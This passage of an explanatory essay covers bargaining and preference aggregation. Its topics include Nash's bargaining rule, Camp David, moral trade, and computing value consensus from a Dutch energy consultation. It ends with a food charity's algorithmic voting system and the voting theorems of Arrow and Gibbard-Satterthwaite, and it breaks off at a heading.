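Suppose Ava and Ben each spread 100 points over the two decisions. Ava gives the boiler 80 and the kitchen 20, and Ben does the reverse. If they settle for a middling boiler and a middling kitchen, each gets half the points on each decision, for a total of 50. If Ava chooses the boiler and Ben the kitchen, each gets 80. The gain comes entirely from their different priorities. If both had given the boiler 80 points, their points would total 100 under any deal, and Ava could gain only what Ben lost.

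In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among possible deals. For each party, subtract what it would get with no deal from what it gets under the deal, then multiply the two gains. Nash's bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product:

$$\max\ (u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the parties' points under the deal, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their points without a deal. If Ava and Ben get nothing when they fail to agree, the products are as follows.

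| Deal | Ava | Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava chooses both | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ava chooses the kitchen, Ben the boiler | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| They compromise on both | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Ava chooses the boiler, Ben the kitchen | 80 | 80 | 6,400 |

Doubling all of Ava's points would double every product, so the same deal would still have the highest product. This means nobody has to work out whether one of her points is worth as much as one of Ben's.

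The rule favours a party that has a good alternative to a deal. Suppose Ben could move to a flat worth 70 points to him, while Ava would still have nothing. The trade now gives a product of only 80 × 10, or 800. The product would be higher if Ben chose the kitchen and also had a one-in-four chance of choosing the boiler. On average Ava would get 60 points and Ben 85, for a product of 60 × 15, or 900. Ben gets more because he needs the deal less, which is realistic but not obviously fair.

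### Sinai at Camp David

The best-known example of such a trade is Egypt and Israel's agreement of September 1978, reached after 13 days of talks at Camp David. Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967. In the usual account, which TRANSCEND's *Camp David* repeats, Egypt demanded all of Sinai and Israel refused, until the negotiators looked at the reasons behind these positions. Egypt cared most about sovereignty, and Israel did not want Egyptian tanks on its border. Egypt could therefore have the land back if it kept its tanks away. The negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* also uses Camp David as an example. Its co-author Roger Fisher helped draft the agreement, according to LitCharts' study guide *Getting to Yes*.

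American records confirm that this trade was part of the agreement. The minutes in the National Security Archive's *National Security Council Meeting* record Defense Secretary Harold Brown telling President Carter, four days before the summit, that demilitarization was probably the most important way to protect Israel from a conventional attack. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings* quotes Carter's diary for 12 September, when he showed Egyptian President Anwar Sadat a handwritten plan for Sinai. The meeting took fifteen minutes, and Sadat asked for only two changes, to the width of the demilitarized zone and to the timetable.

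But if Sadat accepted a demilitarized zone so quickly, the zone can't have held up the talks. Egypt and Israel had used such zones in an earlier Sinai agreement, as the Center for Israel Education's *Sinai II Accords* describes. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, was also ready from the start to return the peninsula in exchange for peace, according to lecture slides from Masaryk University based on Lawrence Wright's history of the summit.

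The two sides were stuck on Israel's settlements and airfields in Sinai. Begin told Carter's national security adviser that his right eye would fall out before he agreed to dismantle a single settlement. His foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, worried that leaving Sinai completely would set a precedent for the Golan Heights, which Israel had taken from Syria. Sadat was willing to accept United Nations forces in the settlement area and was flexible about when the settlers left, but he insisted that they leave. On 15 September he decided to go home, and Carter talked him out of it.

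Hermann Eilts, the US ambassador to Egypt, described what happened next in an interview published by ADST, which collects diplomats' memories. Carter warned Begin that nobody would understand why a peace conference had collapsed over the Sinai settlements. Begin reluctantly agreed to let the Israeli parliament decide in a free vote, and it later approved their removal. Sadat had given up little he valued when he conceded on the demilitarized zone, but he and Begin both cared intensely about the settlements, so neither could easily give way. They resolved the issue because Begin feared being blamed for failure and could leave the decision to parliament.

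The United States also had things to offer, and its officials repeated during the talks that they were ready to supply Israel with military equipment. Quandt (2016), in *Camp David*, recalls that both sides expected the United States to reward their concessions, and he doubts that they would have agreed without those rewards. He had worked on the talks for Carter, so he may overrate the American role, but Egypt and Israel reached no formal agreement from 1974 to 1979 without American involvement.

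The peace treaty that followed in 1979 is still in force. The summit did much less for the Palestinians, who were not there. Eilts recalled that the text on the West Bank and Gaza became vaguer over 18 drafts. Egypt took "autonomy" to mean a path to self-determination, and Israel did not. Like the American legislators who agreed on the word "feasible", they could both sign the same phrase. Quandt calls the autonomy plan a dead letter.

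### When negotiators hide their priorities

Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David*, think Egypt and Israel could have found their trade with less drama. Under their proposed procedure, Adjusted Winner, each side secretly spreads 100 points over the issues. Each issue goes to the side that gave it more points. If one side then has a higher total, it hands over issues, or parts of them, until the totals are equal. Each side ends up with at least 50 of its own points, and no other division would be better for both. Brams and Togman applied this to six issues at Camp David and got a result close to the real agreement. However, Egypt and Israel never assigned any points, so Brams and Togman assigned them, already knowing the outcome. Samuel Lewis, then the US ambassador to Israel, thought that Israel had got a somewhat better deal than Egypt.

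The procedure also depends on both people reporting their points honestly. Suppose Ava learns that Ben has given the boiler 20 points and the kitchen 80. She exaggerates how much she cares about the kitchen, reporting 40 for the boiler and 60 for the kitchen. She still wins the boiler and Ben still wins the kitchen, but he now seems to be ahead by 80 points to 40. To even things out, he has to give her two-sevenths of the say over the kitchen. By their true priorities, Ava gets about 86 points and Ben about 57.

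If Ben has the same idea and reports 60 for the boiler and 40 for the kitchen, he wins the boiler and Ava wins the kitchen. Each appears to get 60 points but really gets 20, because each has won the item they value less. According to Pacific Standard, Brams responds that lying helps only a side that knows exactly how the other will distribute its points. That makes lying riskier, but negotiators who have dealt with each other for years may be able to guess.

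### Trading on moral disagreements

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) extends the idea of trade to people who disagree about what is right. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, while Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

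People with directly opposed views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. This can work even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Rebecca would then value the two campaign donations as much as a single $500 donation to her side. She should accept the trade if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as valuable as a dollar to her campaign.

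These deals require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has given up meat. Ord suggests that people check receipts for donations, or put money in escrow that they lose if they break the agreement. She also has to believe that Paul would have gone on eating meat without the deal. No receipt can prove that, and even Paul may not know whether he would have. Ord therefore expects moral trade to work best between friends and over short periods.

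The few attempts to organize such trades on a larger scale have run into legal trouble. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones so they could swap votes. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, though a federal appeals court later ruled in favour of vote swapping. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to Republicans and Democrats and send the money to charity, but it shut down before making any trades.

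Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Paul might exaggerate how much he would miss meat to get 2% from Victoria instead of 1%. Ord mentions that somebody who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. An open threat to eat more meat unless Victoria pays would work much the same way. In Nash's terms, the threat lowers what she gets with no deal, so she may accept terms that leave her worse off than if she had never met him. Ord replies that people would stop offering such trades if they thought the offers made things worse overall. But Victoria might still find it worth paying this one person, even if her payment encourages others to try the same.

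Ord acknowledges that even an honest trade can harm people who aren't part of it. Egypt and Israel could both prefer the Camp David agreement to no deal, even though many Palestinians thought it made their own position worse.

### When offering more makes things worse

Negotiators who trade in this way assume that people will give up anything if offered enough in return. If Ben refuses to give up the kitchen for a better boiler, Ava can offer to pay for a holiday as well. Such offers can backfire badly when people consider something sacred. Psychologists have found that American students became angry when asked to trade sacred values for money, but often agreed if the stakes were high enough, which led some to call these values "pseudosacred".

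Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on people in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises in question. Ginges and colleagues counted an issue as sacred to someone if they would not trade it for peace, however much their people gained. They found that 46% of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, around 80% of the refugees held the refugees' right of return sacred, and 54% of the students held both Jerusalem and the right of return sacred.

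Each person read a hypothetical peace deal. A random third saw only the basic deal, a third saw it with a material benefit added, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The table shows two of the six experiments.

| | Settlers | Palestinian students |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
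| Material benefit | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years |
| Symbolic concession | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

Adding a material benefit to the deal reduced opposition among people who did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect. It made those who did hold the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violence.

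The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on them, even though these concessions changed little in practice. Under the settlers' basic deal, for example, no refugees would return to Israel anyway. Among settlers who held the land sacred, the odds of intense support for violence fell by about three quarters. The odds of joy at a suicide attack fell by almost half among the refugees, as did the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students. People did not become more confident that the deal would succeed, so they seem to have responded to the gesture itself. But the deals were imaginary, and being less angry about one does not mean accepting a real one.

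Members of the same research group have reported similar results elsewhere. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a follow-up by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues in which offers of money backfired again. Atran wrote for the Library of Social Science (2016) that the pattern also held among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. These results make it less likely that the effect is specific to one conflict, but they aren't independent replications.

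Material benefits don't always backfire. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, cite research in Cyprus in which offering people money increased support for a settlement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots. In their own 2022 survey, 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians each ranked eight possible peace deals and the status quo. Each deal combined changes from a list of eight, such as freezing settlements or sharing water differently, which allowed 256 combinations. From the rankings, Cavatorta and colleagues estimated that the average Israeli and the average Palestinian would both prefer 55 of these combinations to the status quo.

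All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change that Israelis valued most. This fits the finding that symbolic concessions matter. But the survey can't show whether material offers backfire, because Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that people would trade any change against any other, and their averages included people who might refuse such trades.

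They also used Nash's rule to look for the best deals. One of the top three combined recognition with free movement, open access to holy sites and a release of prisoners. This deal let Israel keep building settlements and did not create a Palestinian state. Like Ben with his flat, Israelis had less to lose from no deal. A quarter of them ranked the status quo first, while 41% of Palestinians ranked it last.

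Israelis who had been victims of violence, or knew someone who had been, shared only 23 acceptable deals with Palestinians, compared with 99 for other Israelis. (Cavatorta and colleagues give 29 rather than 23 in their conclusion.) The researchers collected these answers before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and they don't know how many of the 55 deals both sides would still accept.

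## Dutch energy policy and computing a compromise between value systems

Thousands of residents can't easily bargain with each other over energy policy. An alternative is to estimate each person's value system and compute a compromise as close as possible to all of them. Researchers have tried this with data from Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the northern Netherlands.

The Dutch government wanted about half the country's energy to be sustainable by 2030, and the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had to plan its share. Spruit and Mouter (2020), in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, report on the online consultation the municipality held that spring. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, which 45 residents had helped to draw up, and could explain their choices in writing.

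| Option | Average points | Participants who gave it no points |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 31.6 | 160 |
| Residents do it themselves | 23.4 | 275 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 16.2 | 380 |
| Storing energy for the whole country | 13.9 | 402 |
| The market decides | 9.9 | 611 |
| Supplying energy to the rest of the country | 5.1 | 800 |

Spruit and Mouter stress that this was a consultation and not a vote. The options were meant to get people to react and were not actual plans. The participants were also unusual. For example, 45% generated their own sustainable energy, while only 13% of local households had solar panels. Adjusting for sex, age and education changed the averages by two points at most, but such an adjustment would not fully correct for a special interest in energy.

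### From reasons to rankings

The points show which options people liked, but not why. A household that installs solar panels might care about the environment, saving money, both or neither. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues therefore also used the 3,229 reasons that 876 participants wrote, in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024). Four readers had already found 18 values in these reasons, and Liscio and colleagues kept the five that came up most often: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

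Fairness is not on this list, although Spruit and Mouter found it was one of the participants' main worries. People feared, for instance, that they would have to live among wind turbines while the big cities got the power and the money. But they seldom mentioned fairness when explaining their points, which suggests that no option seemed fairer to them than the others. A value can therefore matter a great deal to people and still be missing from the analysis because it doesn't help them choose among the available options.

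To estimate each person's ranking, Liscio and colleagues first used the same table for every participant, showing which values each option serves. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons linked the two. A participant's score for a value is the total number of points they gave to the options that serve it. Suppose a participant gives 10 points to the municipality, 20 to residents, 30 to the market, 20 to large-scale generation, none to storage and 20 to supplying the country.

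| Value | Options that serve it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | All six | 100 |
| Cooperation | Municipality, residents, market, supplying the country | 80 |
| Nature and landscape | All except the market | 70 |
| Leadership | Municipality, residents, market | 60 |
| Self-determination | Municipality, residents, storage | 30 |

This table is flawed because all six options serve cost-effectiveness, so that value always scores 100 and ranks first or ties for first, however people divide their points.

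Liscio and colleagues then used each person's reasons to correct that person's table. If someone supports storage for the sake of cooperation, their points for storage stop counting towards cost-effectiveness. If someone backs the municipality because of leadership and residents because of self-determination, the program detects an inconsistency. It resolves this by no longer counting the first choice towards self-determination or the second towards leadership. Liscio and colleagues also used the reasons to break ties.

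To test the results, two people who knew the consultation read individual participants' answers and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons that both made. Where they agreed, the corrected rankings matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as rankings based on points alone. Simply counting the values in each person's reasons did almost as well. So the reasons help, but the test left out every comparison on which the two judges disagreed, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right, which Liscio and colleagues agree would have been the best check.

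The average ranking of the five values also depends on the method. Leadership came last when the researchers used points alone and first when they used reasons alone.

A municipality that wanted to do this regularly would need software to identify the values in participants' reasons. Liscio and colleagues trained a language model to do this, and it scored 0.64 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. They also simulated a system that checks its interpretations with participants. Starting with the participants whose points and reasons conflicted most worked no better than choosing participants at random.

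Other researchers try to learn value systems from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed programs that infer both what values mean in practice and how much weight an agent gives them, based on the agent's actions or its preferences between two courses of action. They tested the programs on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes. Learning from behaviour avoids long surveys, but it has the same problem as the solar-panel example, since many different sets of priorities can explain the same behaviour. The drivers' priorities were especially hard to infer because the values were correlated, and a route that serves several values at once reveals little about which of them the driver cares about.

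### Finding the closest point to everyone

Once every party has a value system, a program can look for the one that is closest to them all. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, introduced a way to do this and tried it on European countries. In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues applied it to the Dutch consultation. They compute a common ranking of the values and, separately, a common table of which values each option serves. For a single rating, the program picks the number *s* that makes this distance as small as possible:

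$$U_p(s) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - s|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is party *i*'s rating and $w_i$ is how much that party counts. The parameter *p* determines how heavily large disagreements count compared with small ones. Suppose three people with equal weight give ratings of 1, 2 and 9.

| Common rating | Distance from each person | Sum of distances (*p* = 1) | Sum of squared distances (*p* = 2) | Largest distance (*p* infinite) |
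|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 1, 0, 7 | **8** | 50 | 7 |
| 4 (mean) | 3, 2, 5 | 10 | **38** | 5 |
| 5 (midpoint of the extremes) | 4, 3, 4 | 11 | 41 | **4** |

The lowest figure in each of the last three columns is in bold. When *p* is 1, every unit of distance counts the same. Moving the result up from 2 would bring it closer to one person but further from the other two, so it stays at the median. When *p* is 2, a large gap counts for more than several small ones, and the result is the mean. As *p* rises further, the largest gap matters more, until only the two extremes count. A *p* of 3 gives about 4.6.

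Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* the "ethical principle". They describe a *p* of 1 as utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and an infinite *p* as egalitarian, because it minimises disagreement for whoever is worst off. But "worst off" here means only furthest from the result, and such a person might be rich and powerful. The number of people who hold each view also has no effect when *p* is infinite. If a thousand people gave a rating of 1 and one person gave 9, the result would still be 5.

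People can also gain by exaggerating when *p* is high, as they can under Brams's point-splitting procedure. If the person who believes 9 reports 13, the midpoint rises from 5 to 7 and the mean from 4 to about 5.3, while the median stays at 2. Ranking five values limits how far anyone can exaggerate, but a participant could still rank a rival value last instead of second.

### What the choice of *p* changed

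Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 795 of the Dutch value systems, giving each the same weight. The table shows each value's rank in the result, with 1 the highest.

| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
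| Infinite | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

They treat values as tied if their positions differ by no more than 0.05. Cost-effectiveness and nature therefore share first place when *p* is 1, cost-effectiveness leads for every *p* they tried from 2 to 10, and all five values tie when *p* is infinite. Changing *p* never reversed the order of two values here. Moving from 1 to infinity took more account of the minority, reducing the largest gap between any participant's ranking and the common one from three places to two. It raised the average gap by only 8%, but the resulting tie gives no value priority over another.

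The common tables of which values each option serves are even less informative. When *p* is 2, each entry is the share of participants who linked a value to an option. The highest is 45%, for the link between leadership and the municipality taking charge. Since no link had majority support, every entry is 0 when *p* is 1. When *p* is infinite, every entry is 0.5, halfway between 1, for participants who made the link, and 0, for those who did not. With either of these extreme tables, the formula that scored options for Ava and Ben gives all six energy policies the same score.

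The zeros may partly reflect how the researchers recorded the data. Liscio and colleagues report that about 16 of the 30 possible links remain, on average, after their best method corrects a participant's table. The entries in Lera-Leri and colleagues' average table add up to fewer than three links per person, so their individual tables seem to include little beyond the links that people mentioned. If so, a resident who supported storage and wrote only about its cost counts as thinking that storage has nothing to do with nature.

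In the European data on religiosity and permissiveness, the choice of *p* did reverse a ranking. With the 34 countries weighted by population, permissiveness came first when *p* was 1 and, very narrowly, when it was 2, but religiosity came first when *p* was 3 or more. With an infinite *p*, the population weights have no effect. Religiosity then gets 0.58 out of 1, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22, and the other countries don't affect the result.

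A government can't determine from the data which *p* to use. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) recommend a *p* of 1 when many people have taken part and they represent the population well. They suggest an infinite *p* for decisions that affect a few people greatly and the majority hardly at all, such as replacing stairs with ramps. They propose an intermediate *p* when poorer residents are less likely to take part, to give those who do more influence.

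This last suggestion is doubtful, because a higher *p* gives more influence to people with unusual views, who may not be the people missing from the participants. In the example with ratings of 1, 2 and 9, suppose the person who said 1 is the only poor participant, and many others like her stayed at home. Raising *p* would move the result away from her. It would be better to give her more weight, much as Spruit and Mouter did when they adjusted for age and education.

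### Several agreements instead of one

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets participants form separate groups, each with its own compromise. Each participant sets two limits, one on how far the agreed weights may be from their own and one on how far the agreed table of values and options may be from theirs. The program links two people if their value systems are close enough for both. Each person's value system then moves step by step towards those of the people they are linked to, while also being pulled back towards its starting point. Links can form or break along the way. In the end, people who are still connected share one value system, and the rest belong to other groups or stand alone.

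Moving costs a person more when the value is important to them. If a value has weight *w*, changing one of its ratings by *d* costs

$$\left(\frac{d}{1-w}\right)^2$$

In one example, two friends each rate a private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Accepting a rating of 4 would carry a penalty of 6.25 for the first friend and only about 2 for the second. People who care more about safety therefore have more influence on the group's safety rating. This is reasonable if the friends disagree about what safety means, but less so if they disagree about accident rates, because caring about safety doesn't make someone a better judge of those.

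Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch consultation. Four sets of limits, from narrow to wide, produced 45, 8, 3 and 1 groups. The narrowest limits produced one large group and left many residents on their own. (With European Values Study data, three sets of limits produced 11, 2 and 1 groups of countries.) The researchers preferred the eight-group version and worked out how each group's shared value system would rank the six policies. Supplying energy to the rest of the country came first in one group and last in another, a disagreement that a single consensus would have hidden.

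Some of these rankings look odd given the points people gave. The market and supplying the country were the two least popular options in the consultation, yet each ranks first outright in two of the eight groups. These groups may be very small, or the inferred value systems may be wrong. Comparing each group's ranking with the points its own members gave would help show which.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the limits from the distances between participants and gave everyone the same ones, so the limits did not come from the residents either. Inclusion in a group means only that a resident's value system was mathematically close to the others. The resident might still reject the group's agreement, and practical agreement requires them to accept it.

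They report that participants did considerably better under several agreements than under Lera-Leri and colleagues' single one. Doing better here means that the agreement is closer to where a participant started, which is easier to achieve with smaller groups. Putting each of the 876 participants in a group of their own would score best by this measure.

Súdwest-Fryslân also needs a policy for the whole municipality. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest adopting different policies in different areas if one group dominates in each. That could work for some options, since one village could run its own solar cooperative while the next left everything to the municipality, but not for a decision to supply the whole country, which could change the landscape for everyone. There is also little sign that the groups live in different places. Spruit and Mouter found only one clear link between where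 people live and how they divided their points, which was that people near wind farms gave fewer to residents doing it themselves. The groups might be more useful as a starting point for negotiation, because 876 people are too many to bargain directly but could be represented by eight.

### A consensus that nobody holds

Even a well-computed compromise can misrepresent everyone in it. Suppose Ava gives safety 90% of the weight and low cost 10%, and Ben does the reverse. Their average gives each value 50%. In the second shop, boilers P, Q and R would then all score 2, although Ava and Ben each rank the three in a clear order. The compromise wouldn't favour Q, which both might have accepted.

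Combining interpretations can go wrong in a similar way. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a longer version of the guidelines, gives the example of two people who both rank security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. The consensus will also rank security first, but it may include a position on guns that neither person holds. The paper recommends combining interpretations only when the differences are small. Otherwise, the parties could first discuss what the value means, or the researchers could treat "personal security" and "public security" as separate values.

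Abia Alonso and colleagues also propose a different target, which they call minimal decision divergence. This is the value system whose decisions are as similar as possible to those that each person's own value system would produce. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their limits put this principle into practice, but the limits measure the distance between value systems, not between the decisions they produce. Ava and Ben's shared choice of boiler X shows that people with different value systems can make the same decision.

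Liscio and colleagues' reason for computing a common value system, instead of comparing decisions directly, is that values tend to be stable, so knowing them can help a government with later decisions. This is a good reason to study people's values, but the Dutch tables cover only six options, and a seventh would need new judgements about which values it serves.

### What the municipality did

Súdwest-Fryslân settled on its guiding principles in 2020, before any of these attempts to compute a consensus appeared. Twelve residents formed a citizens' forum, Burgerforum Súdwest-Fryslân, which studied the results of the consultation and wrote *De energietransitie als ‘samenbeschikking’ van gemeente en Mienskip* (2020). Its five principles are to preserve residents' happiness, strengthen communities' control over their surroundings, help residents and the municipality work together, distribute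 benefits and burdens fairly, and plan for the distant future. The council adopted the advice in full in September 2020, according to *De RES in Súdwest-Fryslân* (2021) by VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities.

The forum included fairness, which was not among the five inferred values. It also saw that people could want both leadership and self-determination, so it asked the municipality to set a clear direction and then give residents the room, knowledge and money to act within it. Liscio and colleagues' program would have treated a resident as inconsistent for citing leadership in support of one option and self-determination in support of another.

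Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend a panel of this kind to municipalities that can't afford detailed surveys, though they warn that discussion can lead to groupthink or push people towards extremes. Agreement among twelve people also doesn't show that everyone else agrees. The forum asked the council to disturb the landscape as little as possible and to spare places already burdened by earlier projects, but it didn't rank its principles or say where the next wind farm should go.

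## A food charity that let its stakeholders vote through an algorithm

The residents' forum in Súdwest-Fryslân could leave open where the next wind farm should go, but a food charity has to decide where each donation goes before the food spoils. 412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from donors such as grocery shops and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day each of its dispatchers had to place more than 100 donations, and they often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

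The charity wanted to share the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so taking food to poorer ones can mean longer drives for the volunteers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the stakeholders to decide. Each person built a computer model of their own priorities, and the models voted on every donation by ranking the possible recipients. The program combined only these rankings and kept each person's value system separate, whereas the Dutch researchers had merged many value systems into one.

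### Building and checking the models

The 23 participants were three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who volunteered together as one. The researchers chose eight factors for them to weigh, based on what stakeholders had told Lee, Kim and Lizarondo for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The factors included travel time, the recipient organisation's size, poverty in its neighbourhood, and weeks since it last received a donation.

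In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. It scored each recipient with a weighted sum, like the one for Ava and Ben's boilers. People don't always answer consistently, so the program allowed for random error in each judgement and found the weights that best explained the answers.

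In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. In the third, they compared these rules with the learned model without knowing which was which, and saw where each differed from their answers to 50 new pairs. Ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. For the 14 with complete results, the learned models matched 83% of the new answers on average, and the written rules matched 78%.

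Writing rules and comparing pairs could bring out different priorities in the same person. One member of staff favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily work. She chose the model learned from the pairs because she found it more practical. A man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules, even though they matched only 76% of his answers, against 90% for the learned model, because he thought policy should follow from principles. Eight people dropped out before making this choice, but the final system still used their models.

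### Counting the votes for one donation

Nearly all participants thought that voting power should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They reasoned that staff know the whole operation, while donors have no further part in it once the food leaves their doors, and the donors agreed. Each group's votes were then split equally among its members, so one member of staff had about as much influence as five recipient organisations.

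The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count. If there are *m* possible recipients, each vote gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. The recipient with the most points ranks first.

Suppose a supermarket has some cooked food to give away, and a pantry, an after-school club and a shelter could each take it. For simplicity, everyone in a group has the same model, and volunteers and donors share one. Staff give closeness a weight of 0.5, poverty 0.1 and waiting time 0.4. Volunteers and donors give them weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and recipient organisations give them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

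| Option | Closeness | Poverty | Waiting time | Staff score | Volunteer and donor score | Recipient organisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Club | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Shelter | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The Borda count uses only the order of the scores. With 100 votes in all, it works out like this:

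| Group | Votes | Points per vote for pantry | Points per vote for club | Points per vote for shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total points** | | **122** | **154** | **24** |

The club wins, although the staff would have preferred the pantry. In the real system, a dispatcher would make the final choice after seeing the top twelve recipients, with each one's Borda score and average rank in each group.

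One reason to use the Borda count is that the models make mistakes in predicting people's rankings. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the WeBuildAI researchers, informally states a theorem that such errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their Borda scores are sufficiently different. The result is less reassuring near the top of a list of several hundred recipients, where scores may be close, so it helps that a person chooses from twelve of them.

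### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose the shelter has waited a few weeks longer, which raises its waiting-time figure from 0.1 to 0.3. The staff's score for the shelter rises to 0.55, just above the club's 0.53, so the staff's 46 points move from the club to the shelter. The other groups' rankings stay the same. The totals become 122 for the pantry, 108 for the club and 70 for the shelter, and the pantry wins even though nobody has changed their mind about the pantry or the club.

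In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings has some such flaw. When there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always gives a complete and consistent group ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
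- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count breaks the fourth condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Deciding each pair of options by majority vote satisfies that condition but can break the second. If a third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A group can still vote usefully despite Arrow's theorem, but it has to decide which condition to give up. Sen's intersection gives up a complete ranking, which is why it couldn't help Ava and Ben choose among P, Q and R. Instead of relying only on rankings, the program could add up the scores that the participants' models already produce. But then someone has to decide whether 0.1 on a volunteer's scale means as much as 0.1 on a donor's. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses models of 18 of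 the charity's stakeholders to study how a program could learn a rule for combining such scores.

### When it pays to misreport

The staff could also have got the pantry chosen by lying. If the shelter's waiting time had not changed, an honest ranking from them would have put the shelter last, and the club would have won. If they had pretended to prefer the shelter to the club, the pantry would have won by the same 122 to 108.

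Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that the Borda count shares this problem with every voting rule that leaves nothing to chance, allows at least three possible winners and does not let one person decide everything. Under any such rule, somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Drawing a voter at random and choosing that voter's favourite removes any reason to lie, but a donation could then go to a place that almost everyone else ranked last.

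Lee, Kusbit and colleagues argue that misreporting is unlikely to be a problem for their system, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. This is convincing for a single donation but less so over a year, because a pantry's size and neighbourhood hardly change. The director of a large pantry could benefit by always favouring large organisations. Participants did disagree about whether to favour large or small ones, though nothing suggests that they were selfish. A recipient organisation also has only about three votes in 100. The researchers accept that this needs testing in real use.

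### Whether discussion makes voting easier

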